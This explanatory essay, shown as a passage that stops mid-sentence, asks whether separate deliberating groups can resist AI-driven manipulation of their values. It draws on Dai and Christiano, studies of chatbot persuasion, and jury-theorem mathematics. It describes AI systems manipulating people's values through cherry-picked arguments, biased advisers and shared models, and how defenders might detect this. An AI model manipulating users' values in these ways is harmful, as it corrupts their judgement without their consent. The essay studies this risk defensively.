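# Whether diverse, separate groups of deliberators can resist a common attack on their values

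## The idea of using many separate groups to protect human values

People now use artificial intelligence to think through moral and political questions, and this may lead them to values they would not hold after sound reflection. One proposed safeguard is to have many different people or groups reflect on a question separately and to trust what they agree on. As with juries and repeated scientific measurements, several judgements that agree deserve more trust than one, provided they are not all wrong for the same reason. Philosophy, probability theory and experimental psychology all bear on whether separate groups can meet this condition when the same AI systems and arguments reach all of them.

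Suppose a hundred groups in different countries spend a year discussing how much the interests of animals, or of digital minds (computer systems that might have experiences), should count morally. Each group has its own members and meetings, and each has an AI adviser, an AI system that people consult while forming a view. At the end of the year, ninety of the groups give the same answer.

A split of ninety groups against ten is overwhelming evidence for the majority's answer if the groups err independently. Suppose the question is narrowed to a yes or no, and each group is right 55 times in 100. The split then multiplies the odds in favour of the majority's answer by $(0.55/0.45)^{80}$, which is more than nine million. (The exponent is 80 because each of the ten dissenting groups offsets one of the ninety.) But if the hundred advisers are copies of one model, and the ninety groups simply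 ended up with the answer the model favoured, their answers carry no more information than the model's own answer. If the model is also right 55 times in 100, the multiplier is only about 1.2.

The count of ninety does not establish which of these descriptions is true, but it is seven standard deviations above the roughly 55 right answers that independent groups of that quality would produce. So either each group is far more reliable than the example assumed, on a kind of question that has divided philosophers for centuries, or something the groups have in common pushed them toward the same answer. Very lopsided agreement on a hard moral question is therefore a reason to look for a shared cause.

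### Why human values might need protection

Wei Dai, a computer engineer and cryptographer who writes on AI safety, set out the underlying worry in 2018. He saw no reason to expect human values to be free of the problems that machine-learning systems have with unfamiliar inputs. These systems work well on inputs that resemble their training data and can fail badly on others. This can happen when the world changes and no longer matches the training data, which researchers call distributional shift. It can also happen when an attacker builds an input to make the system fail, which is called an adversarial example. For instance, changes to a photograph that are too slight for a person to notice can cause an image classifier to name the wrong animal. People acquired their moral reactions in a narrow range of situations, and outside that range the reactions may be close to random.

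One of his illustrations applies well to the hundred groups. A computer game has accidentally evolved creatures that seem sentient. Most people have no settled intuition about whether the player may switch the game off, or whether the answer changes if the player saves it first but never intends to resume it, or if identical creatures are living in other copies. Refusing to switch anything off is not a safe default, because it could waste resources that would do more good elsewhere.

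An AI system built with good intentions could still damage human values. It could give people power so quickly that their moral development falls behind, or offer them options that some part of their motivation cannot resist. In trying to find out what a person most wants, it could in effect search for inputs on which the person's values misfire. It could also produce, at the person's request, a philosophical argument that is wrong but extremely persuasive.

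Dai considers deliberate attack worse because manipulating people's values is easier than defending them. An attacker can easily measure whether the target has accepted the new values, and a learning system can improve against that test. A defender has to distinguish manipulation from useful discussion, and nobody has a comparable test for that. Cutting off all outside contact would block the attack, but it would also end the conversations through which people improve their moral views. People who are certain of simple values can accept that loss more easily than people who think they still have something to learn.

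Critics of the analogy with machine learning have replied that people can reason explicitly as well as react, and that explicit reasoning has worked in environments very different from those in which humans evolved. Dai granted that intuition and reasoning check each other. He doubted that this check would hold against an optimiser much stronger than a human propagandist, since intuition and reasoning can be wrong in the same direction, and a person can be confident enough in either one to override the other. His November 2025 list of unsolved problems, *Problems I've tried to legibilize*, still includes intentional and unintentional manipulation of humans by AI.

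Many changes in values are welcome. Value corruption is a change in someone's values that comes about through a process they would reject if they understood it, rather than through reasons they endorse. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) describes a person deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. The person knows the facts and believes that the forest has ecological significance, but a conversation with an AI assistant puts them under unconscious pressure to conclude that economic needs should override environmental protection. They still understand the facts about the forest, but their judgement no longer expresses what they value. Similar pressure to put environmental protection above economic needs could also corrupt someone's values, because the definition depends on the process and not on which way the values move.

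Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, draws a similar distinction between persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, and manipulation, which bypasses that process by deceiving them. Dai's hardest case is difficult to classify this way, because a mistaken argument can be fully open to inspection and still be too persuasive for its audience to see the mistake. In an exchange with the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, the attack Dai had in mind looked like an ordinary conversation about philosophy. Under the definition of value corruption, whether such a case counts depends on how the argument reached the person. If an AI system tried ten thousand arguments and kept the one that worked, whether or not it was sound, most people would disown the change in their values once they learned how it had come about.

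Researchers can't easily observe how often anything of this kind happens. Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, the assistant made by Anthropic, where several of them work. They looked for the potential for harm, because researchers can seldom tell from conversation logs what users value. One of their categories was a user delegating moral judgements to the assistant. Severe potential of any one kind appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm more favourably than the average conversation. This finding is more troubling for a group with an AI adviser, because it means that the group's satisfaction with its adviser is a poor guide to the risk of harm.

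### The safeguard as an argument

If a person's intuition and reasoning can check each other, many people might do it better. The safeguard then rests on four premises.

1. Different groups are prone to different errors.
2. The groups err separately: they neither pass errors to one another nor pick them up from a common source.
3. No persuader can move most of the groups to the same wrong conclusion.
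4. Combining the groups' views cancels the errors that they do not share.

If all four hold, an answer that most of the groups reach is much less likely to result from value corruption than an answer from any one group. An error here means a departure from the moral truth, if there is one, and otherwise from what the group would conclude after reflecting in a way it endorses.

The cancelling of errors in premise 4 helps only if the groups' judgments also contain some accurate information. If the groups are guessing, their average is a guess too. For this reason, Condorcet's jury theorem, the classic result on majority votes, assumes that each voter is more likely to be right than wrong.

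Either premise 1 or premise 2 can fail while the other holds. A hundred groups with no contact and no computers might consist entirely of people who eat meat, and their shared interest in cheap meat could bias every group's view of animals in the same way. A hundred groups with very different interests might share drafts and talk one another into a mistake that none would have made alone.

Machine learning gives some reason to doubt premise 3. An adversarial image built to fool one neural network often fools networks with different designs, so having several networks vote tends to give limited protection. People may well differ from one another more than image classifiers do, or in more useful ways, but that is an empirical question.

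Some philosophers have begun to consider the same safeguard for AI. On a podcast from the research organisation Forethought, Matthew Adelstein and Fin Moorhouse discussed whether people could come to trust AI systems with moral philosophy by training them with different epistemic constitutions (principles for how to reason) and checking whether they reach the same conclusions. This proposal depends on the same premises. AI systems with different constitutions could still have learned from the same text, and a gap in that text could mislead all of them.

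### Independence and diversity

A deliberator is a person who reflects on what to value or choose, alone or in a group. Deliberators are conditionally independent if, given the right answer and the circumstances they share, one deliberator's error carries no information about another's. The same definition applies to whole groups. Write $E_i$ for the event that group $i$ errs, $T$ for the right answer and $C$ for the shared circumstances. Then for any two groups

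$$P(E_i \text{ and } E_j \mid T, C) = P(E_i \mid T, C) \times P(E_j \mid T, C),$$

and full independence requires the same product rule for any larger set of groups. The right answer belongs in the condition because competent groups will often agree simply by all being right, and that sort of agreement is harmless.

Shared circumstances can correlate the groups' errors even if the groups do not influence one another. Suppose every group receives the same briefing paper, which has a one in five chance of being misleading. Each group errs with probability 0.9 if the paper is misleading and 0.1 if it is sound. Someone who knew which kind of paper it was could treat the groups' errors as independent, but nobody knows. Without that knowledge, the probability that a given group errs is 0.26, and the probability that two given groups both err is 0.17, compared with about 0.07 if their errors were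 independent. The error correlation, the degree to which deliberators are wrong on the same questions and in the same direction, is about 0.53 on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means that the groups always err together. However many groups there are, the chance that most of them are wrong stays near one in five, the chance that the paper is misleading.

A shared channel is anything that gives information to several deliberators at once, such as the briefing paper or an AI adviser that more than one person consults.

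Organisers can have plenty of one kind of diversity and none of another. Diversity of opinion means that people start from different views, as cattle ranchers and vegans do. Diversity of information source means that they learn about the question through different channels. Diversity of susceptibility means that different people are moved by different arguments or pressures, and it is the hardest kind to see from outside. Ranchers and vegans might disagree about nearly everything and still be swayed by the same vivid story about a suffering machine. Recruiting by nationality, party or religion fairly reliably produces diversity of opinion, but it does not ensure diversity of susceptibility.

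Premise 3 depends on deliberators' susceptibility to persuasion. In a common attack, one persuader tries to move many deliberators to the same conclusion, with either one message for all of them or a different message for each. Variation in what persuades people protects against a single message, since a message that persuades some will fail to persuade others. This variation helps much less when the persuader can write a separate message for every person, because some people would then have to resist every message the persuader can find.

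### Four routes to a shared error

Groups that never meet can still come to share an error through one persuader, one argument pool, one AI adviser or one AI mediator.

A single persuader can win most of the groups by converting a small share of people, if the effect is the same in every group. Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) describes experiments in which a brief conversation with a partisan chatbot shifted opposition supporters in Canada and Poland by up to 10 points. David Rand, a senior author of the studies, said that roughly one respondent in ten in those countries switched their voting intention, compared with one in 25 in the United States. He also said that between a third and a half of the persuasive effect remained a month later in the countries with follow-ups. Suppose that each of the hundred groups has 101 members, drawn at random from an evenly split public,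 and decides by majority. Without persuasion, about fifty groups would land on each side. If a persuader wins over a tenth of the opponents everywhere, support rises from 50 to 55 per cent, and about 84 of the hundred groups return a majority for the persuader's side.

The groups also cannot rely on false conclusions being harder to argue for persuasively. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI model that argued either for or against it. The truth had no consistent advantage, and participants who heard the case for the conspiracy rated the model as more informative than those who heard the case against it. Later corrections reversed the effect. Instructing the model to give only accurate information also greatly weakened its case for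 the conspiracy, but this protects people only if whoever runs the model chooses to give that instruction.

The strongest evidence on the other side is Kalla's (2026) *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. In a field experiment with 3,160 people, some used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. After eight weeks, their attitudes had moved by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no policy question. A single openly persuasive conversation moved people by 0.36 standard deviations, equivalent to 21 points. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because chatbots cannot force users into such conversations. That seems right for ordinary life, but the hundred groups have set aside a year to discuss the very question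 on which a persuader would want to move them, and they would raise it with their advisers themselves.

Separate groups can make the same mistake without any persuader if they share an argument pool, the set of arguments available to the members of a discussion. If nobody has yet published the best objection to counting digital minds, a hundred groups may each reason carefully from the literature and still reach the same wrong conclusion. An attacker could also exploit this by filling the literature with arguments for one side years before the groups convene.

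If people share an AI adviser, its error reaches each of them in private conversations, and they may mistake it for help with their own thinking. According to UNN's *AI can influence public opinion even if its bias is known*, researchers from Cornell University and elsewhere had 2,500 people consult an AI system while writing about issues such as the death penalty and fracking. The researchers had set the system to lean left on some issues and right on others, and participants' views moved towards it in both cases. Warnings about the bias, before or after the task, did not help. A writing task differs greatly from a year of argument with other people, who might notice and resist the bias, though they would be less likely to notice it if their own advisers shared it.

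An AI mediator reads the opinions of a whole group and writes text back to it, often a consensus statement that everyone is supposed to be able to endorse. Several statements might win a group's support, and the mediator's choice among them could favour the same side in every group that uses it. Even a system that only collects opinions can be a shared channel. *What are human values* (2024) sets out a process in which a chatbot interviews participants about their values and then asks them which values they think are wiser in a particular context. If the chatbot nudged participants towards one moral vocabulary, all their answers would reflect the nudge before anyone compared them.

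These routes can also combine, which reduces the effort an attack takes. Someone who controls the model behind a hundred advisers can reach every group with one change to the model, without having to win a separate debate in each. Members of each group would hear the altered advice as the opinion of an adviser they had trusted all year.

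## When agreement between groups is evidence about values

Ninety groups that give the same answer may have ninety separate sets of reasons for it, or they may all share one. In 2001 the philosopher Alvin Goldman described a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. However many followers there are, their agreement gives a newcomer no evidence beyond the guru's own opinion, because it was certain once the guru had spoken.

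Goldman showed this with Bayes' rule, which adjusts confidence in a claim by how much likelier the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Write $X$ for the fact that one person believes the claim $H$, and $Y$ for the fact that a second person does too. Learning both multiplies the odds on $H$ by

$$\frac{P(X \mid H)}{P(X \mid \neg H)} \times \frac{P(Y \mid X, H)}{P(Y \mid X, \neg H)}.$$

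The second fraction measures how much evidence the second believer adds. For a blind follower, both terms of the fraction are 1, so the follower adds nothing. The fraction is still 1 if the follower agrees with the guru only 80 or 40 per cent of the time, as long as the follower is equally likely to agree whether the claim is true or false.

A second believer adds evidence if they would sometimes have disagreed when the first was wrong. They might have studied the question separately, or heard the first person's reasons, looked for objections and found that none held up. Suppose a group that is right six times in ten publishes its answer. A second group adopts the answer unless it finds a mistake, and it catches half of all mistakes without ever rejecting a right answer. Its agreement doubles the odds that the answer is right. Agreement from a wholly separate group that is also right six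 times in ten would multiply the odds by only 1.5. A careful reader's agreement can therefore be stronger evidence than an independent thinker's, unless a persuader has designed the mistake so that careful readers miss it.

### Whether followers can add anything

David Coady thought Goldman had dismissed followers too quickly. In *When experts disagree* (2006), he argued that Goldman's formal argument depends on an illegitimate assumption and that the principle behind it is not true in general. In their overview of the debate, *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, Alves and Posselt explain his example of people who trust a weather forecaster. Even if these people are poor meteorologists, they may be good judges of meteorologists, in which case their trust is evidence that the forecaster is reliable.

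Jennifer Lackey argued in 2013 that a person can also exercise judgement when relying on someone else, by assessing the source and watching for reasons to doubt it. She thought that even a completely dependent opinion can then add support. Someone who merely repeats another's opinion without judgement adds nothing, but she attributed this to that person's irrationality and saw no need for a general rule against counting dependent opinions.

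Barnett, in *Belief Dependence*, replies by distinguishing the follower's assessment of the source from the follower's agreement with it. In his example, Chad, a student in a logic exam, decides that Beth is reliable and copies her answer. Anyone who already knows that Chad judged Beth reliable learns nothing more from his matching answer. They would have just as much reason to trust Beth if Chad had been ill and missed the exam.

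This reply seems right. If ninety groups each tested an AI model and chose it as their adviser, they have made ninety judgements about the model. But if they simply adopted its answer about digital minds, their ninety matching answers add nothing to the model's own. The judgements about the model have some value if groups can tell a good adviser from a bad one. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential for harm, which is a reason to doubt that groups can.

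Barnett also shows that people can depend on one another in the relevant sense without any contact. In one example, Dawn tells the sex of chickens from their head movements, while millions of other people go by the way the birds strut. Each method is right 90 per cent of the time, and nobody ever misapplies either. If Dawn judges a chicken to be female and the millions judge it to be male, an outsider should think the two equally likely, even if each of the millions discovered the strut method alone. Barnett concludes that when it was certain in advance that people would agree, their shared opinion counts only once. By the same reasoning, groups on different continents could count as one if they all settle moral questions by the same gut reaction.

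Some dissent does not show that groups are independent either. In another of Barnett's cases, Chad rolls a die, writes the opposite of Beth's answer if he gets a six, and copies her answer otherwise. He disagrees with her one time in six, but his answer still adds no evidence to hers. If a hundred groups took their answer from one adviser and each had a one-in-ten chance of flipping it, they would split about ninety to ten. So the ten dissenting groups in the opening example do not prove that the other ninety thought for themselves.

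Often nobody knows how a group reached its view. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that people may assume two experts' opinions are unconnected until they learn otherwise. Goldman answered that this is a poor starting assumption because the same third party so often influences people in one field. The assumption seems even weaker for groups that all consult AI systems, since a few companies make the most widely used ones.

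### Ruling out manipulation as the cause

Scientists face the same problem when several experiments agree. Many philosophers have held that the experiments must be independent in some probabilistic sense for their agreement to count as evidence, but Schupbach argues in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* that this misdescribes how good scientific arguments work.

His main example began in 1827, when the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains moving erratically in water. Brown first suspected that the grains' unusual size and shape caused the motion, so he tried pollen from other plants, and it moved too. He then ruled out a vital force in living matter by testing powdered minerals, including a fragment of the Sphinx. Later physicists varied the liquid, the container and the lighting. In 1913 the physicist Jean Perrin concluded that the motion came from unseen movements within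 the liquid. These experiments were far from independent, since any two might share nearly all their equipment and therefore nearly all their possible faults. They were persuasive because each ruled out an explanation that the earlier ones had not.

On Schupbach's account, getting the same result from a further method supports the favoured hypothesis if that hypothesis would explain the result well and a surviving rival would have explained a different result well. In the case of the hundred groups, the favoured hypothesis is that they agree because sound reflection supports their answer. One rival is that their shared adviser pushed them towards it.

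The groups' shared answer could come from sound reflection or from their AI adviser. Another group with the same adviser would probably agree in either case, so its agreement wouldn't help show which explanation is right. A group without an AI adviser is a better test, just as powdered minerals are a better test than more pollen of whether living matter causes Brownian motion. Suppose such a group would agree with probability 0.8 if sound reflection explains the other groups' answer, and 0.5 if the adviser does. Its agreement would then multiply the odds in favour of sound reflection by 1.6.

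Schupbach makes "explains well" precise with a measure that he developed with Jan Sprenger. The power of a hypothesis $h$ to explain evidence $e$ is

$$\mathcal{E}(e,h) = \frac{P(h \mid e) - P(h \mid \neg e)}{P(h \mid e) + P(h \mid \neg e)},$$

which runs from −1 to 1. If the two hypotheses start out equally likely and are the only ones in play, sound reflection scores 0.37 as an explanation of the agreement of the group without an adviser. It scores 0 for a group with the same adviser, if that group was equally likely to agree either way.

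A further group therefore adds evidence only if it would have disagreed had manipulation caused the agreement. A few groups chosen to test particular suspicions are more useful than hundreds recruited for general variety. A group without an AI adviser might still have read the same slanted literature as the others, so the organisers would also need a group that had not read it. A group of cattle ranchers would help test the suspicion that self-interest explains a verdict in favour of animals. Each group must also have had a good chance of agreeing if the answer was sound. A group too isolated to understand the question might disagree whether or not the answer was sound.

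One large difference from Brown's experiments is that a persuader, unlike pollen, can respond to the experimenter's plans. A persuader who learns that the organisers trust the group without an AI adviser can try to reach its members through newspapers or friends. The organisers can then use the group to rule out manipulation through the adviser but not manipulation in general, and they can rule out only the methods they have thought of.

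### What an error about values could be

The argument so far assumes that the groups' moral judgements measure something. Philosophers disagree about what they measure, if anything, and the answer affects how much we can conclude from the number of groups that agree.

If there are moral facts, an error is a departure from them, and the reasoning about experts applies, but with a serious gap in the evidence about who is reliable. Goldman thought that a novice's best evidence about an expert may be the expert's past record. If an astronomer predicts an eclipse over Santa Fe in 2130, anyone there on the day can look up and check. Nobody can check in this way whether a digital mind's interests count, so the assumption that each group is right more often than wrong must rest on argument. If that assumption is false because people share a moral blind spot, adding groups will only make the wrong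 answer look more secure. Coady's defence of followers may not help here, because he denies that there are moral experts whom followers could identify.

Another view is that the right answer is whatever a person or group would conclude after ideal reflection, with full information, a clear head and plenty of time. In a 2021 essay on the limits of idealized values, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued that reflection can be idealized in many ways, which may lead the same person to different conclusions. For instance, someone who hears the arguments about suffering before the arguments about duty might reach a different conclusion if the order were reversed. To decide which kind of reflection is right, the person seems to need some of the values that reflection was supposed to supply.

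If Carlsmith is right, two groups can give opposite answers without either being in error. Near-unanimity also becomes more suspicious, because if sound reflection leads groups in several directions, a common influence better explains why ninety of them reached the same answer. The persuader's attack also becomes harder to detect, because no single group's answer will look wrong if some people would have reached it by sound reflection anyway, and only the pattern across the groups could reveal the attack.

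A third position is that people can judge only the procedure, because there is no separate standard for the answer. They can ask whether the members had the relevant facts, heard the objections and were free from deception and pressure. Deliberative polls, which survey people before and after balanced briefing and discussion, offer one standard for the procedure. On this view, the number of groups that reach a conclusion is not evidence that it is correct. Each group has only the authority its procedure confers, however many others agree with it, so ninety manipulated groups that agree have none. Organisers could still use surprising agreement as a reason to inspect the process. People who must live under the same laws also have a practical interest in how many of them accept a conclusion.

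A check that looks only at how a discussion was conducted can miss value corruption if the persuader privately tested many arguments and kept those that worked. If the persuader tells no lies and answers every objection, an observer would find nothing wrong, because the observer never saw the selection.

### Dai and Christiano on disguised persuasion

Wei Dai and Paul Christiano debated in 2021 whether a defender could detect that kind of selection. Christiano had imagined future automated systems that read people's incoming messages first and warn them of each message's intended effect. Dai asked how such a system would handle an attacker who told an AI assistant to talk to Christiano, for years if necessary, until he adopted some moral theory and began spreading it to his friends. Every message would look like part of a normal conversation.

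Dai suggested one filter, in which Christiano's AI could model what an uncompromised Dai would naturally say and flag anything unusual. But people who think for themselves sometimes change their minds in unexpected ways. Dai's own AI might then advise him to keep a new idea to himself, since voicing it would make him look compromised and might get him blocked. Moral progress would come to depend on what the filters predicted. If the filters were wrong, people could not easily work together to correct them, because any proposed correction might be part of an attack.

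Christiano preferred to judge messages by their effects, regardless of who sent them. He argued that recognising a manipulative message takes about as much sophistication as producing one. If an attacker writes many messages and picks the one it expects to manipulate the target best, an equally capable defender will expect the same effect. The defender can then explain the error to the target or withhold the message.

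Dai replied that the attack might involve a false philosophical claim that neither Christiano nor his AI could recognize as false, since nobody yet knows which kinds of reasoning reliably lead to true philosophical conclusions. He also asked how an AI could work out how far a message would lead a person away from ideal deliberation.

Christiano answered with a simplified case. Let $X$ be the judgement a person would reach after ideal deliberation, expressed as a number, and $X'$ the judgement the person actually reaches. The person's AI sees $X'$ and the attacker's message and forms a best guess, $X''$, about $X$. If the AI knows everything the attacker knows, written $I$, then

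$$\mathbb{E}[X'' \mid I] = \mathbb{E}[X \mid I].$$

The attacker cannot expect any message to move the AI's estimate of the person's values in a chosen direction, because the AI has already allowed for the attacker's reasons for sending it. The message may still change the person's own opinion, and the AI responds by giving that opinion less weight. The result therefore helps only if the AI acts on its own estimate when it differs from the person's opinion. Christiano acknowledged that a real AI would not defer to its user in this simple way and that nobody has a definition of ideal deliberation.

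To model the attack Dai had described, Christiano considered an attacker who thinks of several things a person might naturally say and sends whichever most favours a particular conclusion. He thought a defender could not identify any one such message as manipulation but would notice, after several, that the errors kept favouring the same conclusion.

Some invented numbers illustrate the strength and limit of this reply. Suppose that in an honest conversation each remark is equally likely to push the listener towards X or away from it. Ten remarks in a row would push towards X in about one conversation in a thousand. An attacker who chose the most favourable of four natural remarks each time would produce such a run about half the time, so the run would be strong evidence of an attack. But if the considerations favour X, and nine honest remarks in ten support it, an honest conversation produces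 the same run about a third of the time, so the defender learns very little from it.

Christiano conceded this gap. A capable defender can tell which of two messages pushes harder towards X, but may be unable to tell whether the conversation is pushing harder than honest discussion would, because only the attacker has seen the messages it considered but did not send. He thought the defender would be unable to tell only if the right conclusion depends on things that other people know and the defender does not, or if the defender has reasons to defer to a process involving other people.

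Using separate groups as a safeguard falls within that exception, because each group has to treat the others' conclusions as evidence. But separate groups could also help fill the gap by showing what honest discussion of X looks like elsewhere. If nine in ten of the arguments one group hears favor X, and only five in ten do in the other groups, the first group has a reason to investigate. An attack that reaches every group removes this comparison, so some groups must remain out of the persuader's reach.

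### How much is at stake, and whom people could still trust

Dai and Christiano also disagreed about how much value humanity might lose through bad deliberation. Christiano had proposed separating deliberation from competition. Rivals would take their time working out what they wanted while AI systems competed for money and security on their behalf. He admitted that persuasion is hard to assign to either category, because people can manipulate one another in the same conversations in which they learn from one another.

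Dai expected failures of deliberation to destroy more than half of the future's potential value. Christiano guessed that about 10 per cent would be lost to "easy" failures, which the wisest people alive today could avoid, and another 10 per cent to hard ones. He thought that competition might halve the losses from easy failures by putting groups that reason badly at a disadvantage, but would do little about the hard ones. Among the easy failures, he worried most that people might use AI to make a mistaken view permanent. Even so, he rated the whole problem as comparable in importance to AI alignment, though it received perhaps a tenth or a hundredth of the investment.

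These numbers are guesses, and the gap between them comes largely from different expectations about recovery. Dai suspected that good habits of reasoning had spread because societies that adopted them outcompeted others, and that without that competition the habits might drift as fashions do. He thought public debate was already deteriorating and asked why Christiano was so confident that most people would eventually abandon the bad ideas they had been talked into. Christiano saw little evidence that such decline would be permanent. The disagreement matters for separate groups because a group that escapes an attack can help the others recover only if those others have not yet made their new values permanent and are still willing to listen.

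Another participant feared that the willingness to listen would disappear first. If persuasion became powerful enough, nobody could tell whether a stranger, or the stranger's AI, was arguing in good faith. Small communities whose members trusted one another could go on deliberating, but they could not pass on what they had learned to anyone else, so there would be no way to combine the views of separate groups.

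The communities could try to exchange only their conclusions, since a persuader can do much less with a conclusion than with an argument. But they would then lose the careful reader who catches half of another group's mistakes, because that reader needs to see the reasons. They would also have to trust that the reported conclusions are real, and a persuader who can't win over ninety groups might find it easier to fake their conclusions.

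## What mathematics says about shared errors

Even if every reported conclusion is genuine, someone still has to decide how much weight to give the number of groups that agree. The French mathematician Condorcet gave the first answer in 1785, for a jury voting on a question with one right and one wrong answer. His theorem assumes that every juror has the same probability of being right, that this probability exceeds one half, and that the jurors err independently. Under these conditions, the majority's chance of being right rises with the size of the jury (counting only odd sizes, which avoid ties) and approaches certainty.

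The gain is large even for mediocre jurors. If each is right 60 per cent of the time, the majority of a three-person jury is right 65 per cent of the time, and the majority of a 101-person jury about 98 per cent. As with repeated tosses of a biased coin, the share of right votes settles near 60 per cent as the jury grows. If each juror is right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority of 101 is wrong about 98 per cent of the time.

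Secret ballots do not make votes independent. Voters still share evidence, concepts and sometimes the same overheated room, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) points out.

### An attack that reaches everyone

Suppose a persuader reaches everyone with a misleading argument on one question in five. Each person is right with probability 0.4 on those questions and 0.6 on the rest. Within each of the two types of question, people err independently. Across all questions, each person is right with probability $0.8 \times 0.6 + 0.2 \times 0.4 = 0.56$.

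A majority of 101 people is right about 98 per cent of the time without an attack and 2 per cent of the time under one, or 79 per cent overall. A majority of a million is almost always right without an attack and almost always wrong under one, so its overall accuracy is 80 per cent, and adding more people cannot raise it. If people with the same average accuracy of 0.56 erred independently, a majority of 101 would be right 89 per cent of the time, and a majority of 1,001 more than 99.9 per cent of the time.

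The error correlation behind this loss is tiny. It equals the variance that the attack causes in people's accuracy, divided by the variance of a single right-or-wrong answer:

$$r = \frac{0.8 \times 0.2 \times (0.6 - 0.4)^2}{0.56 \times 0.44} \approx 0.026.$$

Two people would both be wrong on 20 per cent of questions, compared with 19.4 per cent if their errors were independent. Someone comparing one pair of people would need nearly 6,000 questions with known answers to distinguish that correlation from zero at the usual significance level, and ethics does not have them.

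An observer cannot detect the attack from the vote either. In a large crowd, about 60 per cent choose the right answer if there is no attack and the wrong answer if there is one. An observer who began undecided and sees a 60–40 split should be 80 per cent confident in the majority's answer, whether the crowd has ten thousand members or ten million.

### Why more jurors cannot correct bad evidence

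Mathematicians knew before this century that votes could be correlated. In 1992, for example, Krishna Ladha studied votes shaped by a few dominant schools of thought. Dietrich and List (2004) write in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that in models of this kind, a growing jury's chance of being right still approaches certainty, though more slowly, as long as the correlation is not too high.

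Dietrich and List argued that most real juries face a worse problem, because all the jurors hear the same witnesses. If each juror instead inspected the crime scene from a different angle, every new juror would bring new evidence, and Condorcet's conclusion could hold. But when jurors share the same evidence, adding more of them doesn't correct for evidence that misleads. If the wind blew an innocent person's hair to the scene, a thousandth juror would find the hair as incriminating as the first did.

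In their model, the truth affects the evidence, and only the evidence affects the votes. Each juror is more likely than not to read the evidence as an ideal observer would. As the jury grows, the majority almost certainly reaches the ideal reading, but that reading is wrong when the evidence is misleading. The majority's accuracy therefore approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading. This also limits how confident anyone can be in the verdict. Suppose that guilt and innocence start out equally likely, the evidence is misleading one time in ten, and a court convicts only if guilt is more than 95 per cent probable. Even a unanimous jury of ten million could not justify a conviction, because its verdict could raise the probability of guilt to at most 90 per cent.

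Later work extended the argument from evidence to everything else voters have in common. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, proved a theorem in which large crowds are fallible but still better than small groups. They had to weaken Condorcet's condition on accuracy because it conflicts with his condition on independence. The worked example shows this conflict. Across all questions, people are better than chance, at 0.56, but their errors are not independent. Their errors are independent only when attacked and unattacked questions are considered separately, and people are worse than chance on the attacked ones.

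Their replacement condition requires people's accuracy to exceed one half by any given amount at least as often as it falls short by that amount. The example meets this condition because accuracy is 0.6 four times as often as it is 0.4. As the crowd grows, its chance of being right rises towards a limit of 0.8.

A frequent, weak attack can break that condition and make a crowd less accurate than one of its members. Suppose a persuader attacks on six questions in ten, and each attack cuts each person's accuracy from 0.9 to 0.45. One person is right 63 per cent of the time. A very large crowd is right only 40 per cent of the time, because once an attack pushes average accuracy even slightly below half, the majority is almost certain to be wrong.

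### What the effective number leaves out

A common way to express the cost of correlation is the effective number, which is how many independent deliberators a correlated group is worth. Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, a mathematical preprint on building reliable systems from unreliable parts, derives it from the variance of the share of right votes. If $n$ people have average accuracy $p$ and every pair has error correlation $r$, that variance is

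$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\,\bigl[1 + (n-1)r\bigr].$$

For independent people the bracket would be 1, so the correlated group's vote share varies as much as that of

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)r}$$

independent people. As $n$ grows, this number approaches $1/r$. At a correlation of 0.1, a committee of a thousand is worth about ten independent voters. In the worked example, 101 people are worth about 28, and no crowd is worth more than about 38.

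The effective number measures how much the vote share fluctuates, and it can be a poor guide to whether the majority is right. Suppose there is no attack, but everyone reads the same briefing paper, which is equally likely to be good or excellent. People are right 60 per cent of the time with the good paper and 90 per cent with the excellent one. The correlation between their errors is 0.12, more than four times that in the attack example, and the effective number never exceeds about eight. Yet the majority of a large group is almost always right, because both papers leave people better than chance.

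Aksu's "shared-cause voting floor" is the limit that the probability of a wrong majority approaches as the group grows. It equals the probability that $p(S)$ is below one half, where $S$ is everything the voters have in common and $p(S)$ is each voter's accuracy in those circumstances (setting aside circumstances in which it is exactly one half). The floor is 0 for the briefing papers and 0.2 for the attack. The result is close to the earlier limits for shared evidence and common causes, but it makes clear that low correlation does not guarantee a reliable majority. The group facing the attack has the lower correlation of the two, so an organiser who chose by correlation would choose the group that a persuader can defeat.

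The error rate also depends on how the shared influence varies. Aksu shows that if it follows a bell curve, as in many simulations, any positive correlation keeps the majority's error rate above some minimum, however large the group, because there is always some chance of circumstances bad enough to mislead most people. If each person is right with probability 0.6 and the correlation between people's underlying leanings is 0.1, the majority in a group of any size would be wrong at least a fifth of the time. Nobody knows which distribution describes persuasion about values, and a persuader who chooses when to attack need not follow any fixed distribution.

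### The share of people an attack can move

So far the attack has affected everyone equally. Now suppose that it works only on a share $s$ of the crowd, whose accuracy falls to 0.2, while everyone else stays at 0.6. Average accuracy under attack is

$$0.6(1-s) + 0.2s = 0.6 - 0.4s,$$

which is above one half if $s$ is below one quarter. A large enough crowd then survives, since, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, a growing majority can approach certainty even if many members are worse than chance, provided that the members are competent on average. If half the crowd is susceptible, average accuracy falls to 0.4, and the majority fails as it did in the first version of the attack.

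Just below the threshold, a group must be very large to resist attacks reliably. If a fifth of people are susceptible, a majority vote among 101 people is right in about 67 per cent of attacks, and a vote among 1,001 is right in about 91 per cent.

The threshold depends only on how many people the attack moves and how far, so diversity of susceptibility protects the crowd and diversity of opinion alone does not. In general, if people have accuracy $p$ when left alone and $a$ when an attack has worked on them, the majority survives while

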